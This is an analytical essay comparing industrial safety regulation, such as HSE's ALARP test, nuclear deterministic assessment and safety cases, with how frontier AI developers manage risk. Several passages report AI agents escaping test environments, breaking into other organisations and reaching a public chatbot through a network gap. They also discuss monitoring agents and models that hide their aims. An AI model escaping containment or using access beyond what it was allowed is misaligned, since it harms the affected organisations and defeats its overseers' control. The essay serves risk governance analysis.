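Limits from other industries are little help in choosing the level. Most regulators seem to have copied one another's limits on risk to individuals, but their limits for large accidents differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. HSE warns that its group criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

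### Thresholds on capability

By the time Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that set capability thresholds. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving substantial help to a person making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer must have in place before a model reaches that point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* found in December 2025 that companies still set thresholds only on what models can do, not on the resulting risk.

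In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the level for hacking that it had been unable to rule out in August. In response, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI could do this without knowing how many criminals would have used the model.

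But a company can rewrite its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under HSE's framework, a chemical company cannot justify running a plant in the unacceptable region by pointing out that a competitor runs one too.

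When assessors do state a level of risk, they may give only a word. METR, for example, used "low" for the risk of AI escaping human control after further development along the lines of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Readers can examine METR's reasons, mainly its extrapolation of the time horizon, but they cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The difference matters because a government that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a power station breaking down would not accept the same chance of losing a city.

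### What the law asks for

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. Before a company puts such a model on the market, it must identify the large-scale risks, analyse them and determine whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat these steps.

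CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must define measurable tiers in advance and base them on the model's capabilities. Defining the tiers in advance stops the company from relaxing its standard just before a release. However, the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a risk estimate might be an expected loss of $31 million a year, while a tier might be the ability to break into a defended network. Someone still has to work out how the expected loss relates to the capability.

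The Code requires both risk modelling and risk estimation. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and they find no consensus on what those methods are. A strict reader could demand causal models with structured elicitation and stated uncertainty, while a lenient one could accept capability tests and a written argument, since that is what most companies do. The Code allows less advanced methods only where they can conclusively rule out the risk, which somewhat favours the strict reading. It also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

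California's SB 53 also leaves the method open, according to Jackson and colleagues. Its definition of catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, uses almost the same number of deaths as HSE's group limit. But HSE's limit includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, and California's definition does not. Developers can therefore use the definition to identify which harms to take seriously, but not to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

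### Designing against a worst case

Some safety rules do not use accident frequencies, an approach engineers call deterministic assessment. The regulator and the designer agree on a short list of severe but credible accidents, and the design passes only if the designer shows that the plant would survive each one.

Touzet and colleagues give the nuclear industry's standard example, the sudden loss of a reactor's cooling water. The analyst assumes that a cooling pipe breaks and that the worst single failure in the safety systems happens at the same time. The emergency cooling must still prevent damage to the core. The analyst does not have to estimate how often pipes break. Similarly, a manufacturer must show that an airliner can climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy goes further and excludes probabilistic assessments from submarine certification because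 nobody can verify them. It relies on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as hull tests and steel records.

Some national rules for chemical sites, such as the French planning rules at the time of the ASSURANCE exercise, take the same approach. HSE, which does use frequencies, says that under uncertainty it may have to focus more on an accident's consequences than on its likelihood.

An assessment that leaves out frequency still depends on judgement, since the ASSURANCE teams also disagreed widely about lethal distances. It still depends on frequency too, because experts leave an accident off the list of "credible" accidents if they think it too improbable. Touzet and colleagues say that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict accidents like the one at Three Mile Island.

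### A worst case for AI

In chemical accident planning, the amount of chemical in the tank limits the worst case. No such quantity limits the harm from an AI system, which depends on how many people use it, what they want, what it connects to and how many copies run at once.

Touzet and colleagues give three reasons why a fixed list of accidents does not work for current AI. General-purpose systems have too many possible behaviours to list, and new capabilities emerge. Models can find ways around a rule, so a well-defined safety boundary may not hold. And nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of a system.

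Parts of the method could still carry over. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations after a misconfiguration gave some test agents a way out. Under the aviation rule against single catastrophic failures, a developer would have to assume that the misconfiguration will happen and show that something else would stop the agent, but would not need to know how often such a misconfiguration leads to a break-in. The FAA's definition of a single failure would also be useful. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the same weakness might affect both, so the two safeguards would count as one until somebody showed otherwise.

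A developer can also create a limit where no natural one exists. An agent that can spend at most $1,000 from one account cannot directly lose more than $1,000 of its owner's money, whatever goes wrong inside the model. The bank has to enforce the cap, since the agent might get around a rule in its instructions. Caps like this work for money, computer access and physical machinery, but not for information, because once a model has given someone a usable method for making a pathogen, no cap on the model limits what that person does with it.

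Capability thresholds are already a partial version of deterministic assessment. The developer assumes that people will misuse a dangerous capability and requires safeguards without estimating how many will try. Thresholds lack the second half of the nuclear method, in which the designer shows that the safeguards hold in a specified accident. A nuclear engineer can calculate the fuel's temperature from physical laws, but an AI developer can only have people attack the safeguards, and better attackers might succeed where those people failed.

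### Using both

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, in different proportions. Banks rely mostly on estimated probabilities of loss, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a specified recession. The navy relies mostly on verified evidence, and uses probabilities for new technology such as lithium-ion batteries, for which it has no record. Nuclear plants must withstand a fixed list of accidents, which guarantees a minimum of protection, and analysts then use probabilistic methods to look for dangerous combinations of failures that the list left out.

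The paper proposes the same approach for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, the paper would also require deterministic proof of safety. Since nobody can give such a proof for current systems, it calls for research into AI systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe.

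The comparison supports using both methods, because each covers a weakness of the other. It gives less support to the claim that the probability of the worst harms must be zero. A reactor that passes its deterministic tests can still melt down in an accident outside the list, and the aviation limit is one in a billion rather than zero. A proof about an AI system would have similar limits. It might establish that an agent can never send data outside a given network, provided the hardware works and the engineers described the network correctly. It is much harder to state, let alone prove, that a model's answers will never help anyone cause an epidemic, because the same explanation of how a virus replicates can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

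## Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable without a number

A British operator whose risk is below the limits must still reduce it until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This means weighing each possible safeguard against the risk it would remove, but British companies routinely satisfy HSE without estimating that risk. An AI developer, which has no credible estimate to offer, might be able to do the same.

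### The test from a mine road

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides secure. According to HSE, this is still the key case because the courts have given little guidance since. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, in money, time or trouble, and may leave out a safeguard only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

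The burden of proof is therefore on the owner. A company that has no idea how large a risk is will find it hard to show that the risk is insignificant.

Under HSE's guidance, the risk includes harm to the public as well as to workers, but only from reasonably foreseeable hazards. HSE gives more weight to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. The sacrifice includes the cost of installing and running the safeguard, lost productivity and any temporary shutdown, minus whatever the safeguard saves the company. HSE ignores the company's size and ability to pay, because it wants the same standard for everyone.

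No court has fixed how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE thinks it should grow with the risk, and HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous installations, gives working values. A company may reject a safeguard that costs more than one or two times its benefit if the risk is close to broadly acceptable. At the edge of the unacceptable region, the cost must be at least ten times the benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' document that summarises HSE's view, writes the test as a formula. The company need not adopt the safeguard if

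cost / benefit > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor.

### One safeguard at four frequencies

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million, lasts 20 years, and would prevent an accident that kills 10 people and that the company expects once in 10,000 years. Over its life the safeguard saves 10 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.02 lives on average. HSE's note valued preventing a death at about £1 million. At an illustrative £2 million per death, the benefit is £40,000, leaving aside property damage. The safeguard costs 25 times as much, so the company may reject it even at a disproportion factor of 10.

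| Expected frequency of the accident | Benefit over 20 years | Cost divided by benefit | Required at a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | £4 million | 0.25 | Yes |
| Once in 1,000 years | £400,000 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Once in 10,000 years | £40,000 | 25 | No |
| Once in 100,000 years | £4,000 | 250 | No |

The answer changes at an accident frequency of once in 4,000 years. With a factor of 1, it would change at once in 400 years, so the choice of factor can move the boundary tenfold. HSE acknowledges in its note that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the ASSURANCE teams' estimates often differed by more than that.

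The frequency affects the calculation twice, because it also helps to determine the factor. Suppose the ten victims live beside the plant and are always at home. If the accident is expected once in 10,000 years, their individual risk is at the edge of the unacceptable region, the factor is 10, and the company must spend up to £400,000. If it is expected once in a million years, the benefit is £400 and the factor is at most about 2, so the company need spend at most about £800, which is 500 times less even though the accident is only 100 times less frequent.

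HSE therefore asks companies to vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion holds, especially when they use the calculation to reject a safeguard. For AI it often would not. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of an epidemic killing 100,000 people by a tenth. At £2 million a life, the epidemic would cost £200 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, the middle half of the forecasts of this risk ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. At 0.005%, the safeguard prevents an expected £1 million of harm a year, a fiftieth of its cost, and the developer may reject it, but at 1% it prevents £200 million and the developer must adopt it.

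If the same safeguard cost £500,000 a year, however, it would be worth its cost even at 0.005%. The missing frequency matters much less for cheap, effective safeguards, so a developer could not use the uncertainty to justify leaving them out.

### What HSE accepts in place of a calculation

HSE inspectors rarely ask for this arithmetic. They usually compare what a company does with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law when a company applies them properly. Good practice can be an official code, a technical standard, a trade association's guidance, or an unwritten but well-defined industry custom.

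HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets conditions for recognising a practice as good practice. It must take account of risk and cost, favour removing the hazard or controlling it with physical engineering over relying on procedures and protective equipment, and make clear where it applies. A company that follows such a practice need not weigh risk against cost again, because whoever established the practice has already done so. Its own low risk estimate does not normally justify doing less. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes good practice as the minimum, regardless of the estimate.

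Where good practice does not determine what is required, HSE expects an explicit evaluation of the risk, with more rigour as the risk rises. Even then, inspectors can decide many cases from the cost of a safeguard and the number of casualties it would prevent, perhaps with a crude cost-benefit calculation. In high-hazard industries, good practice may not be enough, so the company must review its accident scenarios, find and follow the relevant good practice, look for further ways to reduce the risk, and adopt any that are reasonably practicable.

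This is a problem for new technology. A company is most likely to need an explicit evaluation where there is no established practice, and in those cases there are often no accident records to evaluate.

HSE deals with the difficulty through precaution. Its note for hazardous installations applies the precautionary principle when there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. The science must also be too uncertain for a cost-benefit calculation to rule out a safeguard with confidence. Where uncertainty is large, companies should adopt measures that are reasonable on their face. When the consequences could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure.

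In a 1993 case against the Science Museum in London over bacteria in its cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the main safety statute means the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had been in danger. HSE takes this to mean that a company must deal with a hazard even when, or especially when, nobody knows how likely it is to cause harm.

Precaution gives a company a reason to add safeguards but doesn't determine when it has added enough. Most people would call the £500,000 safeguard reasonable on its face but would probably disagree about the one for £50 million. HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines but says it does not intend to change the principles of the framework for tolerable risk (HSE, 2025).

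### Miller's reasoned argument

Miller reviewed Britain's main laws on workplaces, chemical sites, offshore platforms, nuclear plants and railways, and found no requirement to quantify risk. He reports that regulators have accepted his safety cases without risk figures for both offshore installations and chemical sites.

Miller's alternative is a "well-reasoned argument" with headings for the hazards, how severe each could be, who is close enough to be harmed, which scenarios are foreseeable, and which standards apply. Whoever writes the argument then considers controls in order of preference, starting with removing the hazard, then substituting something safer, preventing the accident, separating people from it, and limiting the damage. Procedures and protective equipment come near the end. The writer must also explain why the company rejected any standard or any obviously promising measure.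 Miller advises writing the argument first, finding the gaps, and only then commissioning studies to fill them.

Miller gives the example of a control room that must withstand an explosion. A company using QRA would estimate how often explosions of each strength occur, put a price on lives and calculate how strong a wall is worth building. Miller would look at the pipes, the activities nearby and the possible sources of ignition, and choose the worst leak that is reasonably foreseeable, say from a 25 mm hole in the worst place. An explosion model gives the pressure on the wall, and the company builds the wall to withstand it. Everybody can see what the company assumed, and an engineer who thinks a 50 mm hole is foreseeable can say so.

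Miller also claims that only this kind of argument is legally admissible, citing the Royal Statistical Society's guides on statistical evidence in court. That claim is too strong, because the guides concern probabilities that expert witnesses present to judges and juries, the Edwards judgment itself includes the phrase "a computation", and HSE's inspectors use cost-benefit calculations. His claim that regulators do not insist on numbers is better supported, because he has obtained regulators' approval, although he gives no figures for the cost savings he reports.

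Miller's method needs less information than QRA, but more than it seems to. Choosing the 25 mm hole means judging that larger holes are too unlikely to design for. Miller would also dismiss accidents that need several independent failures at once, but AI safeguards may not fail independently, since an attacker who defeats one may well defeat the next. Most importantly, the method drops failure frequencies but still needs dispersion models, explosion models and probits. An AI developer who copied it would have the list of headings and the controls, but for most harms no models for calculating the consequences.

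### The offshore rule and the case for keeping QRA

From 1992 to 2005, British law did require offshore operators to quantify risk. After the Piper Alpha fire, the government introduced safety cases, which are written demonstrations that the operator of an oil or gas platform has controlled its risks. Miller reports that the 1992 regulations called for "suitable and sufficient" QRA and required that accidents disable a platform's temporary refuge, where the crew shelter, less than once in 1,000 years. The 2005 revision dropped both requirements. Miller suspects that the ASSURANCE results, published in 2002, were part of the reason, but offers no evidence beyond the timing.

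Pipeline operators still use the calculation, although it is no longer required. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) is a new edition with an updated value for preventing a death and updated examples. Some critics would rather improve QRA than abolish it. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, a summary from the oil industry's technical press, observes that refinery explosions and rail fires keep happening although risk assessments imply they should almost never occur. It proposes linking QRA to bow-tie diagrams so that managers can use it to track how risks change from day to day.

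Defenders often argue that QRA can compare safeguards even when its totals are wrong, because the same errors affect both estimates. Miller replies that if one risk is 5 ± 1 and another is 4 ± 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3, so the analyst cannot be sure which is larger. If both figures are ten times too high, so is the difference. He is right about the size of the difference, which an analyst needs to know to compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost. But an error that multiplies both figures by ten leaves their order unchanged, and the ASSURANCE teams did agree fairly well on which accidents were most likely. QRA may therefore help a company choose between two equally expensive safeguards without showing whether it has to buy either.

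### How engineers treat design faults

Software engineers faced the same problem of a missing number decades ago. Relays wear out, so counting the failed ones gives a failure rate. A programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. No practical amount of testing can show that such failures are rare enough. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore treats the two kinds of failure differently.

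Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, outline how engineers use safety integrity levels of this kind. The engineers assess the risk, derive the level the protective system must meet, and then decide how to achieve it. For example, suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the company will accept one burst in 50,000 years. The protective system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to level 3 of 4 in IEC 61508.

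For the hardware, the engineers calculate whether the parts are reliable enough. For the software, the standard lists development techniques and recommends them more strongly as the level rises. At levels 1 and 2 it recommends tests that run every branch of the program, and at levels 3 and 4 it highly recommends them. It recommends formal methods most strongly at level 4. These methods specify a program mathematically so that engineers can prove things about it.

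The standard relies on the expectation that more rigour leaves fewer mistakes, though Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about the levels. Still, it shows that a mature industry can require rigour in place of a measured failure rate.

Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, and would like industry standards for the hazards behind them. However, the AI levels depend on what a model can do, whereas a safety integrity level depends on how much a particular plant needs to reduce risk. It therefore still depends on a frequency, here one burst in ten years. The software techniques would also have to change, because they help engineers find mistakes in a program that people designed. Nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a language model, so the techniques would have to govern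 how developers train it.

### Safety cases for AI

A safety case, as usually defined, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the nuclear and offshore tradition to the most capable AI models, proposing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

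Anthropic published sketches of safety case arguments in 2024 and said they were not full safety cases, which could run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic thought a safety case would ideally establish an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, a number that ALARP might let developers do without.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Most AI safety cases start from a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions engineers made throughout its design, as well as on test flights. The York researchers also criticise a published template for arguing that a model lacks hacking ability. The template cites evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyber attacks,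 but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Their own outline has one top-level claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophe. It lists two dangers under that claim, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides its aims. For each danger, the developer argues separately about development, deployment and the period afterwards, and supports each argument with evidence.

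They then work briefly through the weapons danger. The training data contain relevant material that developers cannot remove completely, so developers train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, they also teach the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains. An ALARP assessor would also ask about removing part of the dangerous material, since developers may be unable to remove all of it but could remove some. They would have to say how much that would help and what it would cost.

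In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

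*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes several features of the procedure that Miller might approve of. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the team must respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If a new problem, such as a weakness in the network's security, undermines the case, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run. Engineers must also keep records that agents cannot alter.

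The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers. This answers part of the York criticism. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the September guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks.

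### Taking one AI danger through the test

The risk of an agent escaping from a training or test environment is a good test case, because it is well documented and OpenAI has described its safeguards and some of their costs.

The scenario is foreseeable. Before July 2026 a developer might have argued otherwise, but not after agents attacked Hugging Face.

Some of the relevant good practice comes from computer security, where engineers have long isolated untrusted programs, limited their privileges and kept logs. For AI agents, OpenAI now says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. This fits HSE's preference for physical controls over procedures, but no regulator has examined this one company's statement the way HSE examines a trade association's guidance.

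The next question is what else the developer could do, and why it has not done it.

| Further measure | What is known about the sacrifice | What an ALARP argument would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Not training models to hack | Loss of a capability that defenders also want | Why the benefits cannot be had another way |
| Cutting the whole cluster off from the internet | Rebuilding research systems; delayed research | Why the developer did not do it sooner |
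| Monitoring everything the agents do | About 20% more computing for the activity monitored | Which activity it leaves unmonitored, and why |
| Pausing a run when nobody can clear an alert | Lost training time | Why the time limit is 30 minutes and not 5 |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach is false. OpenAI also says the stricter security caused significant costs and delays. HSE would count those delays as part of the sacrifice, but would expect the company to keep them as short as possible. It would not accept a company's inability to afford the safeguard as a reason to omit it.

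OpenAI tightened its network restrictions in August, but in September an agent got through a gap and queried a public chatbot. An ALARP record from August would have to list the stronger forms of isolation that the company had considered and why it rejected each. OpenAI's dissent procedure could produce such a record if the dissenter had to name safeguards that the training team had left out. An outsider could then judge the decision by what the company knew at the time.

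A developer can give a reason for rejecting a measure without citing a frequency. It might say that a second monitor built on the same model would share the first one's blind spots, or that the 20% would protect more people if it went to a different safeguard. Other reasons, such as "our competitors do not do this", fail however rare the danger is, because they address neither the risk nor the sacrifice that the Edwards test weighs against it.

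HSE lets a company count risk that a safety measure transfers elsewhere against the measure's benefit, but only if the company has control over that risk. This would matter for misuse if stricter filters on a developer's model sent some attackers to an open-weight model without filters. The developer does not control that model, so it could not easily use the transferred risk as a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

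Some decisions would still depend on the estimated probability of harm. Isolation and logging look reasonable on any plausible estimate. But leaving a model unreleased for a year because it might help somebody start an epidemic would be a very large sacrifice, and whether that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it avoids depends on the disputed probability.

### What the practice of a young industry proves

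One objection is that AI companies would be judged against standards they wrote themselves a year or two ago. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, the earliest from 2023. HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both had published safety policies when their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Practices for pressure vessels have been used for decades, whereas OpenAI expects to revise its guidelines within weeks.

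The industry replies that standards are coming. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". In November OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce this. The leaders argue that common standards would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, which resembles HSE's reason for ignoring a company's ability to pay.

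That reply would be stronger if somebody outside the industry made the final decision. HSE judges trade associations' guidance before accepting it, and it can reject a chemical company's safety case. OpenAI's own executives hold its vetoes. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case confirms a decision that managers have already made. A colleague's written dissent reduces that danger, but both the colleague and the executives work for the company that wants to train the model.

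Good practice can be useful without proving that a system is safe. A developer that leaves out isolation its competitors use has a great deal to explain, even if the competitors' isolation is untested. A developer that matches its competitors has met only the minimum, and must still address whether further measures are reasonably practicable. Comparing a developer with immature practice therefore gives much better evidence that it has done too little than that it has done enough. Practices borrowed from computer security deserve more weight than newer methods of shaping a model's behaviour, because attackers have been testing them for decades.

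### Whether to build the system at all

Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP could help when a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, so that the severity and the risk both seem infinite. They point out that under ALARP the person responsible may go ahead once further reductions in risk would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm counts as infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing it, and the test would require every possible safeguard, including not building the model. ALARP therefore gives a usable answer only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe.

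For nuclear power, HSE considered only the safeguards that a power station should have, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear energy against the remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders similarly say that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer's ALARP argument can show that it has taken the reasonable precautions for a project, but the decision to go ahead with the project has to come from elsewhere.
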